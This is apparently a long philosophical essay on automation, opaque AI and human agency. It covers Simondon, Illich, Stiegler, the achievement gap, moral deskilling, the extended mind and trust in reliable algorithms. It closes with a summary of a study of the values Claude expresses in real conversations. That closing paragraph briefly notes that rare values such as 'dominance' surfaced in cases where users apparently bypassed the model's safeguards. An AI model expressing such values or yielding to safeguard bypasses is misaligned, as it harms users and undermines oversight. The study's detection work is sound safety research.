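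Engineers who train a system choose relatively few of its features. For example, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Danaher and Nyholm (2020) point out in *Automation, work and the achievement gap* that its strategies surprised its creators as well as professional players. The creators hadn't put the individual moves into the program, so they couldn't explain a move by remembering why they had chosen it.

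Engineers who train a model know a good deal about it that a spectator doesn't, such as what they rewarded in training and which earlier versions failed. This resembles a baker's knowledge of dough. Vico's account allows for such knowledge, because he thought that people understand nature best where they can reproduce its effects by experiment. Engineers can experiment on a learned model by retraining it with one part of the training changed. A hospital that buys the finished model lacks even this knowledge. If the supplier had an AI system design the model, the supplier's own engineers may know little more than what they asked for and how they tested the result.

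Vico also thought people could understand institutions that no individual had designed, because they have the same kind of mind as the people who made them. This argument applies less well to a learned model, whose internal features may mean nothing to any expert.

### Simondon and the machine one can only use

The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon cared more about who could keep improving a machine than about who first made it. In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958), he argued that modern culture treats machines as mere utensils. *Openness and Closure* (Morato, Viana and Reigeluth, 2025) explains that he saw this as a form of alienation more basic than the one Marx found in capitalism. It arises when people have no part in designing a machine or in its continued invention. They know what goes in and what comes out, but they can't repair the machine or adapt it to a new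 purpose.

Owners can be alienated in this way too. A factory owner keeps the profits but may know his machines only as entries in the accounts. Giving his workers shares would make them richer without helping them understand the machines any better.

Simondon's remedy was the *open* machine, whose parts people can separate and replace, and whose behaviour they can partly adjust. The owner of a bicycle, for example, can see how the chain drives the wheel, change the brakes and fit a child seat. A phone with a glued-in battery is closed, and most owners buy another phone when the battery fails. Simondon denied that full automation was the highest form of technology. A closed machine works well only in the conditions its designers expected, and it tends to become obsolete when those conditions change.

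Morato and colleagues apply this to AI. A judge may rely on COMPAS, an American program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, without understanding how it does so. Software developers can be alienated as well if each works on one small piece of a system. Explainable AI, a set of methods for showing people why a model produced a result, might make such systems a little easier to understand. For example, a bank could use these methods to show a rejected applicant how much her income and credit history counted, where the data came from, and what would happen if she earned more. She might then challenge the decision or join others in demanding different rules.

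But an explanation doesn't let her change the model, and companies often try to stop users from "gaming the system". She may also lack the education to understand the explanation. When a user asked ChatGPT how it had counted the days between two dates, it displayed lines of Python code, which explain the count only to someone who reads Python. Morato and colleagues warn that a simplified account can instead give people a false sense of control.

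A system can be open to its users without letting each of them change whatever they like. A hospital, for example, has good reasons not to let every nurse alter its ranking model on a busy night, but the nurses could meet every month, propose changes and see how each would have affected last month's queue. This would give them a part in developing the model, though they would still depend on engineers to make the changes.

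### Illich and the power of experts

Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic, thought that tools became dangerous when only experts could understand them. By "tools" he meant institutions such as schools and hospitals as well as physical devices. *Conviviality, the Internet, and AI* (Beinsteiner, 2020) explains Illich's reasoning in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973). If ordinary people can't build or repair a tool, they have to accept it in the form that experts offer. Experts can then influence how everyone else lives, and they gradually also come to decide what counts as a good result.

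Illich compared this condition to prison. Prisoners in a rich country may receive more goods and services than their families do, but they have no say in how those things are made or what to do with them. He wanted people to have *convivial* tools, which they could use for their own purposes and shape together. He admired simple devices such as toothbrushes and sticking plasters.

Illich thought that a technology typically passes two watersheds. At first it solves a clear problem, and later the profession that runs it uses that success to justify demands on everybody. In medicine he dated the first watershed to 1913, when patients first had a better than even chance of successful treatment, and the second to 1955. Cars were another example. In 1974 he calculated that a typical American man gave more than 1,600 hours a year to his car, including the hours he worked to pay for it, and travelled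 7,500 miles, an average of less than five miles an hour.

The date Illich chose for medicine looks wrong. Age-adjusted American death rates from heart disease have fallen by more than half since 1955, largely through advances that depend on specialists. Illich answered that such figures leave out loneliness, prolonged suffering and the frustration that treatment itself can cause. These harms are real, but few patients would give up heart surgery to avoid them.

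Complicated tools also don't always give experts power over everyone else. Beinsteiner cites free software such as GNU/Linux, whose code anyone may read and change. Most users never will, but they can turn to many independent programmers, so no single group controls the knowledge. Self-learning algorithms are harder to make convivial, because publishing a model doesn't enable outside experts to understand how it produces its results. Beinsteiner fears that people may be unable to recover this kind of knowledge. Still, outsiders may be able to retrain a published model for their own purposes, which would give them part of the freedom Illich wanted.

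### Borgmann and the stove

In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), the American philosopher Albert Borgmann described a loss that has little to do with power. He compared a wood-burning stove, which warmed a household and gave it a centre, with central heating. In his example, the father cut the wood, the children kept the firebox full and the mother built the fire. The cold stove marked the start of the morning, and people gathered near it for warmth. Central heating provides more warmth with almost no effort, and the family can spend the evening in separate rooms.

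Borgmann called this pattern the *device paradigm*. A device separates a commodity, such as warmth, from the machinery that produces it, and makes the commodity available instantly, everywhere, safely and easily. The machinery is hidden behind a wall, where engineers can replace it with something quite different without the family noticing. But the stove had also given the family skills, shared tasks and a sense of the seasons, which the radiator does not provide.

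The same thing can happen when someone has a language model draft a letter of condolence. The widow receives kind and well-chosen words, but the sender hasn't spent an evening remembering her husband, which was a large part of the purpose of the letter.

Borgmann proposed that people protect a few demanding activities, such as running or cooking and eating together, without giving up conveniences like central heating. He called these activities *focal practices*. The proposal is modest, but its effect may be limited. When a family can turn on the heating, lighting a fire for pleasure doesn't bring them together in the way that the need for warmth once did.

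### Stiegler and knowledge that doesn't come back

Bernard Stiegler, a French philosopher who drew on Simondon and Marx, tried to explain how whole societies lose knowledge. Marx had written in the 1850s that in a factory the skill belongs to the machine and no longer to the worker. Stiegler called the worker's loss *proletarianisation*. Dillet (2017) explains in *Proletarianization, deproletarianization, and the rise of the amateur* that Stiegler meant a loss of knowledge, whereas proletarians in the usual Marxist sense do not own the means of production.

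Stiegler didn't think putting knowledge into objects was harmful in itself. People have always done so, and they learn from the objects in turn. A cook writes down her recipe for soup, and her grandson practises it until he no longer needs the book. If a factory makes the soup instead, the recipe still exists, but nobody at home learns it. *The problem is proletarianisation, not capitalism* quotes Stiegler's phrase for this second case, "an exteriorization without return".

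Stiegler distinguished three kinds of knowledge that people lose in this way. Nineteenth-century factories took over workers' know-how. In the twentieth century, mass consumption weakened the art of living, because people had to keep adapting to new products instead of forming habits of their own. Dillet also mentions self-checkouts, where customers do the cashier's job. In the digital age, Stiegler thought, people are losing the ability to theorise. One of his examples was Alan Greenspan, a former head of the American central bank, whose expertise he believed financial algorithms had made redundant.

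This worry has an old precedent in Plato's *Phaedrus*, where an Egyptian king says that writing will make people forgetful because they will rely on marks outside themselves. People often cite the story to show that such fears are foolish. *Automation and Loss of Knowledge* argues that nobody has measured what people lost when they took up writing, and that one false alarm wouldn't prove the next one false. Following Stiegler, it treats technology as both poison and remedy. The loss does harm if people don't use the time they save to learn something else. This is the best version of the view, and it fits the history of writing well, since few people can now recite an epic but readers have gained far more knowledge than they could have memorised.

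The same essay applies the argument to large language models. It compares them to a man who memorises sentences from a book without understanding them and repeats them in debates, where he will sooner or later use one in the wrong place. The essay holds that language models likewise process information but know nothing, and that people who rely on them may let real knowledge lapse. The claim that the models know nothing is doubtful, because they now solve problems that defeated human experts. But the worry about people doesn't depend on that claim. Someone who only copied a model's answers would not understand the subject, even if the model understood it perfectly.

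Nony (2024), in *Proletarianization of the Mind*, worries less about software writing poems than about machines collecting data for other machines to use. Someone who writes a note knows what she has written. But when an app records how long she pauses over a photograph, and another program uses this to choose what she sees next, she may never learn that the information exists. Nony thinks this makes people's behaviour easier to steer and narrows their experience. The woman has lost some control over what others know about her, but it seems odd to say that she has lost knowledge she never had.

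### The achievement gap

An achievement gap opens when a machine does the part of the work that would have entitled a person to take credit. Danaher and Nyholm present it as the reverse of a responsibility gap, because it concerns praise instead of blame. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. Achievement is an important part of what makes work meaningful.
2. Other things being equal, an achievement is greater if its result is more valuable, if the person contributed more to it by something other than luck, if they committed more effort, time or training to it, and if they acted voluntarily.
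3. Automation tends to leave people with less valuable tasks, to weaken their contribution to the final result and to reduce what they have to commit.
4. Automation therefore tends to open achievement gaps and, unless something else compensates, to make work less meaningful.

The second premise explains why a lottery winner hasn't achieved her wealth, even though she bought the ticket. It also allows a professional runner's marathon to be a greater achievement than a beginner's, even if the beginner struggles more during the race, because the professional has given up years to train. The argument doesn't rely much on voluntariness, since many people already work only because they need the money.

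For the third premise, Danaher and Nyholm look at people who keep their jobs and work alongside machines. Mechanics who keep a factory's robots running resemble a band's road crew, who matter to the concert but don't play in it. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm has no chance to show foresight. An engineer who designs a car for robots to build keeps more of the credit, but few people have such jobs. Even supervisors can lose credit if the machine learns for itself, as AlphaGo's creators lost credit for its moves.

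But AlphaGo's creators could take credit for AlphaGo, which seems a greater achievement than winning a game of Go. *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the thesis, that automation may produce achievement gaps, from a strong version, that it reduces people's opportunities for achievement overall. The argument supports the weak version well. The strong version also requires estimating the new achievements that machines make possible and how many people can reach them. Danaher and Nyholm suspect that these achievements will go mainly to an elite. This is a plausible prediction about jobs, but it doesn't follow from the nature of achievement.

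Daniel Tigard, who also denied that there is a responsibility gap, replied in *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*. He agrees that automation threatens meaningful work but thinks talk of "gaps" rests on several conceptual ambiguities. One difficulty is that effort doesn't always add to an achievement. Danaher and Nyholm themselves accept that finding an easier way to do something can be an achievement, and that people can't earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily difficult. If the nurse finds that the model lets her look after twice as many patients well, it hardly counts against her that she puts less effort into ranking them.

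Employers could also try to compensate workers with more freedom, better training or closer friendships with colleagues. Danaher and Nyholm doubt that this would be enough for someone whose only task was to staple papers together. Automation may also leave that worker with fewer colleagues to befriend.

### Moral skill and practice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor extends the argument from craft skills to moral skills. She calls their loss "moral deskilling", which Green's *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling* defines as losing skill at moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. Vallor's *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013) starts from Aristotle's view that people become honest or brave by repeatedly acting that way, at first with guidance from someone who already does. Good intentions are not enough, because an honest person must also learn whom to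 tell the truth, when and how.

If machines take over decisions about lethal force, soldiers will no longer get this practice. Keeping a person on the loop doesn't solve the problem, because a supervisor needs to have made many similar decisions, and learned from her mistakes, before she is fit to overrule one. The first people to supervise the hospital's ranking model would be nurses who had ranked patients for years, but their successors might never have done it. Textbooks can't replace the practice, and Vallor doubts that simulators can, because nobody's life depends on what happens in them.

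Vallor thinks the loss of moral skill would matter even if machines made better decisions than people. Many people would be sorry if nobody could make beautiful objects by hand any more, however good the factory-made ones were, and she holds that moral skill is worth far more than craft. This is a persuasive reason to preserve the skill somewhere, but a much weaker reason to let soldiers kill civilians whom a machine would have spared. Vallor seems to accept this, since she suggests allowing automation where human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate, and otherwise using AI to give soldiers better information and feedback on their decisions.

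Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, objects that people don't learn right and wrong separately for each job. In the My Lai massacre of 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in the Vietnamese village of Son My. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot whom Vallor regards as a model of military virtue, landed between fleeing villagers and the advancing troops. Hovd points out that Thompson had grown up in a family that valued integrity and denounced racism, and had been active in the scouts and his church. If people could learn to judge the conduct of war only by experiencing it, elected politicians would also be unfit to oversee an army. Hovd thinks technology is more likely to cause moral deskilling by changing what military institutions are able to do than by stopping individuals from forming a good character.

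Vallor's defenders could reply that even people of good character must recognise that something is wrong before they can act on it. Thompson acted when he realised from his helicopter that a massacre was taking place. An equally decent person watching scores on a screen might not have realised it. A kind and honest newcomer to the emergency department will want to help the quiet child but may not notice that the child is dangerously ill. Both sides may be partly right if ordinary life teaches people to care about the right things and practice in a job teaches them to recognise those things at work.

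Distance from the fighting doesn't by itself seem to remove moral skill. Rebera and Wood (2025) argue that drone pilots in Ukraine have shown that military virtues still matter. But Vallor could answer that those pilots get practice because they still decide whom to attack.

### Knowledge, credit or status

Critics may suspect that some of these complaints are about status. Lee Sedol retired in November 2019, saying that even if he became the best human player he would no longer be at the top. He had lost his rank to AlphaGo, as he could have lost it to a stronger human, but he kept his knowledge of Go and his eighteen world titles. One could reply that a human champion eventually grows old and gives others a chance, whereas nobody expects the machines to get worse. Even so, losing one's place at the top is a weaker ground for complaint than losing an ability that other people depend on.

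The nurse loses knowledge if she stops noticing grey skin, credit if the model finds the patients she used to find, and status if the hospital decides that a cheaper assistant can watch the screen. She could suffer any one of these losses without the others. Better pay wouldn't help her notice the next sick child, though regular practice might preserve that skill without restoring her pay. Borgmann's family lost a reason to spend the evening together, which neither training nor pay would replace.

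### Makers or everyone

One objection to Simondon and Stiegler, who both thought that the loss affects everyone, is that it affects some people much more than others. A retired central banker outdone by an algorithm is still rich, while a warehouse worker who follows an algorithm's route may lose her job if she is too slow. *The problem is proletarianisation, not capitalism* criticises Stiegler for treating inventions as the main cause of historical change and neglecting profit. Steam power, for example, replaced water power in British industry partly because of where owners could find cheap labour. *Overcoming Simondonian Alienation* (2022) likewise argues that Simondon underestimated political and economic causes.

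These criticisms are fair, but they don't show that the wider loss isn't real. A rich man and a poor man may both be unable to repair their heating, though only the rich man can easily pay someone to do it. Higher wages would help the poor man pay for the repair, but neither man would learn how to do it himself.

Most people never made most of what they used, and people have always depended on one another's skills. Borgmann's family didn't cast its own stove; it relied on the knowledge of the foundry workers who did. But a hospital that uses an opaque learned model may be relying on knowledge that no person has.

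### Work that few people enjoyed

Much of the work that machines replaced was miserable. Robert Caro's account of Texas farms before electricity arrived in the late 1930s cites a federal study which found that an average farm family of five used 200 gallons of water a day. Pumping it by hand and carrying it to the house would have taken one person 63 eight-hour days a year and 1,750 miles of walking. Women did much of the carrying, and few are likely to have missed it. The stove, too, was less appealing to the person who had to get up first to light it.

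Defenders of making can accept all this. They claim that some work gives people understanding, company or pride, and that a machine can remove these along with the drudgery. Borgmann kept central heating, and Stiegler wanted to use the time that machines save. The better test of whether work has this value is whether people continue it when they are free to stop. Hardly anyone carries water by choice, but many people grow vegetables, knit and bake bread when they could buy better versions for less than the materials cost.

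These hobbies suggest that people can keep much of the value of making things without needing the product. It is harder to make room for this at work. A nurse, for example, can't keep patients waiting so that she can enjoy using her judgement. If the hospital wants her to keep that skill, someone has to set aside time for practice and pay for it.

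## The view that delegation can increase human agency

Defenders of delegation think that handing over tasks can increase people's agency, even when they don't understand how the delegate does the work. A nurse who lets an automated system rank her patients loses practice at ranking them, but she may gain an hour each shift for patients who need her. Defenders think people have gained much of their freedom through trade-offs like this. Someone who had to grow her own food, set her own bones and check every claim she relied on would have little time for goals of her own.

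The view that delegation can increase human agency is plausible only if the delegate is reliable, its interests or those of whoever runs it coincide with the user's, the user can stop delegating, and someone, not necessarily the user, understands the work. An opaque AI system can fail any of these conditions, and which failure matters most depends on the argument for delegating.

### Depending on experts

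Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine getting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He argues that the beliefs can still be rational, because a layman may believe a claim if he has good reason to think that an expert has good reason to believe it.

B's reasons concern A's training and research. They aren't evidence for *p*, and the case for *p* gets no stronger when B learns that A accepts it. B may be unable to do, judge or even understand the research himself. Hardwig did so badly at first-year calculus that he doubted he could ever follow the evidence for relativity.

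He concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A person who tried to do so on every subject would end up with crude, untested beliefs. B can raise objections, but only someone with A's expertise can judge how good they are.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper from 1983 with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The team then searched more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Hardwig thinks either people can know things without having the evidence, or the community knows them and no individual does.

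This is a good answer to the view that relying on what one can't follow is always a loss. But Hardwig also says that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. The nurse relies on the hospital, which relies on the supplier, whose engineers can't explain why the model ranked one man below another. The first problem for this argument is therefore that no one in the chain understands the ranking.

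The engineers have test results. If the model was right about 95 of every 100 similar patients, that is some evidence that it is right about this one, and people often trust a black box because of its record. But nobody has the kind of reason that would show when a patient is an exception.

Hardwig says a layman may reject an expert's opinion if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. He thinks such suspicions matter less between experts, who can test one another's arguments directly. Even experts are partly in the layman's position when they use an opaque model, so the supplier's motives matter to them too.

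Deference has a drawback even when it is rational. Willard (1990) argues in *Authority* that it tends to close off debate, though he doesn't think the solution is for each person to master every complex field. If all the hospital's doctors defer to the model, there may be nobody left who can challenge its rankings.

### Saving thought for when it matters

The philosopher and mathematician Alfred North Whitehead rejected the advice that people should always think about what they are doing. In *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), he wrote that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them. *A review of Alfred North Whitehead’s “Introduction to Mathematics”* (2024) credits him with foretelling the rise of automation, but his subject was notation. To multiply 47 by 36 on paper, people add 282 and 1,410 to get 1,692, and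 few think about why the method works. Multiplying the same numbers in Roman numerals, XLVII by XXXVI, takes much more thought. In a passage reproduced in *Shelves of Technical Books*, Whitehead compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which are limited in number, need fresh horses and should come only at decisive moments.

Wood and Rebera apply a similar idea to opaque systems. They treat judgement as a finite resource that tiredness, stress and too many decisions can use up. Their main example is a military commander who can cope with the present threat but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. She might let an opaque system intercept incoming missiles so that she can think clearly about everything else.

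Other things being equal, they think people should not deploy opaque systems. The commander should use one only if she would otherwise run out of the judgement she needs, and only after looking for a more predictable system or a subordinate who could help. She must also have some understanding of how the system works, what mistakes it might make and how severe they could be. If she has only a little, she should set tight limits on where and when it operates.

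Wood and Rebera think that trained judgement can make up for some of what people can't see inside a system. An operator can learn to tell when a system is near the limits of its ability, much as a skilled animal handler learns to read small signs of what an animal is about to do. Explanations of the system's outputs may help, but they don't replace this familiarity. People also need honesty and courage to admit when they are too tired to decide well. If a commander lacks these qualities, Wood and Rebera want her superior to make the choice for her.

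In the hospital, the nurse might rank everyone herself on an ordinary night. After a coach crash, she might let the model rank the people with minor injuries while she examines the others. She would stay in practice and have the model's help when she most needs it.

The proposal has some weaknesses. Wood and Rebera suggest that people who have delegated a task should end the day with almost no judgement left, since otherwise they delegated too soon. That would be a bad rule for an emergency department, where another ambulance may arrive five minutes before the shift ends. The people with the most reason to delegate are also the most tired, so they may be the least able to tell whether the model suits the case. Wood and Rebera also admit that they have no sure way to prevent the loss of a narrow skill if people always delegate the same task first.

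Whitehead's argument depends mainly on reliability. People can multiply without thinking because the method provably works for every pair of numbers. A learned model may do well on patients like those in its training data and badly on others, with no difference on the screen. If the nurse has stopped thinking about the rankings, she is unlikely to notice. Familiarity also helps less with a model than with an animal, because a supplier can replace a model every month, while a handler may work with the same dog for years.

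### Tools as part of the mind

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that some of a person's thinking can take place outside her head. They begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. Players take about a second to rotate a shape by 90 degrees in their minds, but only about 0.3 seconds to rotate it with a button, including the time to select the button. They often press it to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant did the same job, people would count its work as part of thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

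They extend the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to visit a museum and remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in the notebook he always carries. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called the address to mind. Clark and Chalmers think the same is true of Otto before he opens his notebook, because it plays the role in his life that memory plays in hers. They point to four features of the case:

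1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. He can get the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

They aren't sure that the fourth is necessary for belief.

If they are right, some apparent losses of knowledge may not be losses. Otto hasn't lost the museum's address by keeping it on paper. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes later theorists who hold that tools can complement the brain rather than copy it, as props and written plots helped actors remember and switch between many roles. In the same way, a nurse and a model together might detect more than either would alone.

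It is less clear that a language model can be part of someone's mind. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that automatic acceptance, which helps make Otto's notebook part of his mind, is the main way teams of people and AI fail. Someone who uses a model well checks its answers, so she is consulting it much as she would an adviser. The paper instead calls such systems "AI extenders", a term from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold that doesn't require automatic acceptance. Because these systems are adaptive and capable, their users risk losing the abilities the systems extend, becoming dependent on the systems or being manipulated through them.

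Nyholm (2023) considers another possibility, that AI technologies enable people to behave in artificially intelligent ways. This may describe the nurse more accurately, since she makes better decisions with the model but is no better than before at ranking patients without it.

The idea of the extended mind first raises a problem about whose interests a tool serves, and only then about whether its user understands it. Otto wrote his own notebook and nobody else profits from its contents, whereas a company can change an AI assistant overnight for reasons its users never learn. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe new information if someone had tampered with his notebook, but they don't answer the question. The philosopher Queloz worries that powerful people could use personalised AI advisers to manipulate their users. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized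 Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that his proposed design would rule out such interference if developers honoured it. That condition is demanding, and users of an opaque system can't easily check whether developers have met it.

Treating a tool as part of someone's thinking could also give that person a claim against the people who control it. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that users experience restrictions on such a system as restrictions on their own thinking, so an institution needs a stronger justification for imposing them. It also holds that disrupting the system needs justification even if the system only supports the user's thinking. This seems fair, but it also shows how much power a supplier has over someone who can no longer work without its product.

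### When less control is better

Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem*, thinks that whether more control is better depends on who controls whom or what, whereas most arguments about AI assume that it is always better. Self-control is usually good and may be valuable in itself, whereas controlling another adult is usually wrong. People can also want too much control over ordinary things. A self-driving car that obeyed every order might stop in the middle of a motorway because a passenger told it to.

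Nyholm separates five aspects of control over a thing:

- whether it follows one's values, wishes or instructions;
- how well one understands it;
- whether one can monitor it;
- how precisely and easily one can intervene;
- whether one can change or stop it.

Each aspect comes in degrees, and different people may have different ones.

Nyholm suggests that an AI system that pursues people's goals could be an extension of their own agency. Controlling it would then be a form of self-control that an individual or an organisation could exercise. Losing control of it would be a little like getting drunk and losing control of one's car. This part of his argument supports keeping control.

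He grants that control over mere tools is usually good, and his doubts about control mainly concern robots that look and behave like people. He is sceptical that robots will ever have minds like ours, but he thinks complete control over a humanoid robot could symbolise one person's control of another, and that having no control over it might be unsafe. He would therefore avoid making humanoid robots without a strong reason.

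According to Chin and colleagues, the philosopher Daniela Vacek replied in 2023 that people should want limited but considerable control over AI. Complete control would remove much of the point of having a capable system. Vacek also argues that controlling another person isn't always wrong. For example, a teacher may stop a pupil from smoking in class but may not choose his friends. This makes Nyholm's dilemma much less severe, because people can object to domination and still accept supervision.

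A manager who delegates a report and then rewrites every sentence gains nothing by delegating it. If she leaves the wording to someone else, she may have more control over whether the whole project finishes on time. Similarly, the hospital can keep control over how many patients come to harm without controlling the order of the queue.

But the hospital keeps this control only if it can stop using the model. Its contract may let it cancel at a month's notice, but that is of little use if none of its nurses can still rank the patients in a full waiting room. For this argument, the most immediate danger is losing a practical way out, which could happen even if the hospital understands the model well.

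### Life without necessary work

Some philosophers think people could live well even if machines did all the necessary work. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole but doesn't carry it there, because accepting a less efficient method makes the game possible. Suits imagined a utopia in which people had everything they needed without effort. He argued that they would spend their lives playing games, and that even building a house would be a game because no one would need to do it.

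John Danaher develops this idea in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He argues that paid work is bad for many people and that they should welcome its automation, although he worries that machines could weaken their agency in the rest of life. People could merge with machines to keep up, but Danaher prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, in which people devote themselves to games and other projects with limited stakes. They could still develop skills, make friends and achieve difficult things, just as people still train for marathons even though cars are faster. This would partly make up for the opportunities for achievement they lose when machines take over their work.

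In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if technology made effort unnecessary in leisure as well as work. People would have less reason to exercise, for instance, if a pill had the same benefits. He thinks life could still contain pleasure, rich experience and activities that people value for their own sake. People could also set purposes for themselves or for one another. If a woman asks her brother to sing at her wedding, for example, only he can do what she asked, even if a machine has a better voice.

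At the end of Suits's own book, the Grasshopper foresees that people will decide a life of nothing but games isn't worth living, and will persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than those built by computers. Many people want to be needed. A nurse could become extremely skilful by practising on simulated patients, but she wouldn't be helping any child recover. Bostrom's singer suggests a partial answer, since people may still need particular friends and relatives even when nobody needs their labour.

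Even if games and friendships are enough, people would depend completely on the machines that provided everything else. If something went wrong, a society in which nobody had nursed for fifty years could not go back to nursing the way a nurse on holiday can. Here too, people would probably lose the ability to withdraw before anything else, and would then depend on whoever controlled the machines still wanting to provide for them.

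### Trusting a surgeon and trusting a model

A patient who agrees to an operation gives up almost all control. Once he is unconscious, he can't follow what the surgeon does or stop her, and she may be unable to explain how she judges how hard to pull on a stitch. If it is reasonable to trust her, it may seem equally reasonable to trust a model with a better record than hers.

The model may well be more reliable. A hospital can test it on 10,000 past cases before using it, which it can't do with a surgeon. But running the same model again is less useful than asking a second surgeon. Suppose two surgeons each miss a certain problem in one patient out of 20. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it in only one out of 400. A fixed model with the same error rate would still miss it in one out of 20, even if run twice on each record. Surgeons who trained together share some blind spots,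 so the real advantage of a second surgeon is smaller, but a mistake in a widely used model can recur in every hospital that uses it.

The patient can usually ask for another surgeon, but he probably didn't choose the model that ranked him in the emergency department, and he may not know that it exists. A surgeon can also give reasons for operating. Some of these may be rationalisations, but other surgeons know enough about the body to question them.

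A surgeon may earn more if she operates, so her interests don't always match her patient's. But she can lose her licence, and she may have to face his family. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) argues that expertise is a form of power, so a trustworthy expert has to be responsive as well as competent. If the patient is a violinist who fears numb fingers more than pain, a good surgeon can change her plan. The ranking model can take account of his fear only if its designers included a place to record it. A language model could discuss the violinist's fears at length, but he would still need reason to think that its advice served him rather than the company that supplied it.

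ashe vazquez nunez, who has written about AI's effects on Go players, regards personal notes as part of an extended mind and thinks that extending minds is great, but points out that most delegation used to be between humans. Licences, second opinions and lawsuits grew up around human delegates, and a hospital that replaces a surgeon's judgement with a model's doesn't automatically get equivalents. Wood and Rebera hold that a machine can take over the tasks in a person's role but never the responsibility. If a model plans the operation and a surgeon carries it out, the hospital has to settle beforehand who will answer for the plan, and give that person enough time and knowledge to reject it.

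## Can anyone check the values of a system they cannot inspect?

A surgeon who has to answer for a model's plan needs grounds for thinking it serves her patient, and she can't get them by reading the model's weights. On van de Poel's account, a design can embody a value even if no one can see how. But a value can be present without anyone knowing it, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require someone to be able to *show* that a system responds to the right reasons. The surgeon could study how the model has behaved, ask researchers to examine its internals, or check only the plan.

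### Trusting a reliable process

The philosopher Juan Durán thinks people can be justified in trusting an algorithm without knowing how it works. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) defended this view, called *computational reliabilism*, for computer simulations, and *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends it to machine learning. Durán holds that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. An algorithm is reliable, in his sense, if it tends to give true outputs most of the time over a suitable range of cases. A good record suggests that an algorithm has this tendency but doesn't guarantee it.

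Nobody can observe a tendency directly, so Durán looks for signs of it, which he calls reliability indicators. He distinguishes three types:

1. Technical performance, such as accuracy, low error rates and good results on unfamiliar data.
2. Scientific practice, meaning that the algorithm's categories fit established theories and that people who know the subject helped to design and test it.
3. Social assessment, in which other people debate the results, try to replicate them and ask whether the algorithm achieves the goals and values its makers intended.

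People trust microscopes on similar grounds. Most biologists could not design a lens, but they know that its makers relied on the laws of optics and that colleagues would dispute a strange observation.

Durán uses a notorious example to argue that accuracy isn't enough to justify believing a system's outputs. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces, and reported about 95% accuracy. To check that the network hadn't just memorised the pictures, they retrained it on the same photographs with random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would achieve. Durán still thinks nobody should believe its outputs, because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws, courts and social circumstances, and no accepted theory connects these with the curve of a person's mouth. He argues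 that seeing inside the network wouldn't have justified its outputs either, because it would only have revealed which facial measurements produced them.

Computational reliabilism is therefore stricter than trusting whatever scores well. It also gives a hospital little reason to rely on results from elsewhere. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations came close to the local doctors' best judgement. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally.

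Acting on a system's advice may require stronger justification than believing it. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises work that applies computational reliabilism to medical AI and concludes that doctors should assess even a reliable system's recommendations before following them.

Durán admits that he has no general rule for weighing indicators that conflict. Values raise a further difficulty, because his account explains when people may believe that an output is true. In one of his examples, a programmer can fairly easily define health as having normal bodily measurements, but a community that considers blood transfusions harmful will regard a member who has had one as unhealthy, whatever the measurements. An algorithm could be perfectly reliable about health in the programmer's sense and no use to that community. Durán's third type of indicator includes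 whether an algorithm achieves the intended values, but somebody still has to find out whether it does.

### Values in real conversations

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, tried to find out which values Anthropic's Claude models express when people use them. They took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answers depended more on judgement than on facts. A Claude model then listed the values that the assistant expressed in each conversation, counting any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to influence an answer. For example, if someone complained about a job that didn't suit them and the assistant suggested reshaping the role, the model might record "personal agency". Human reviewers judged the labels accurate 98.8% of the time.

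This produced a list of 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Many of the others depended on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" came up unusually often in advice about relationships, and "historical accuracy" in answers about controversial events. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations, typically when the user wanted something harmful. It tended to state its own values more openly in those conversations.

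The method also detected undesirable values such as "dominance" and "amorality". These were rare, and most appeared in about 0.01% of conversations, or about thirty each. Huang and colleagues used them to find possible cases of users bypassing the model's safeguards, and reported these cases to Anthropic's safety teams.

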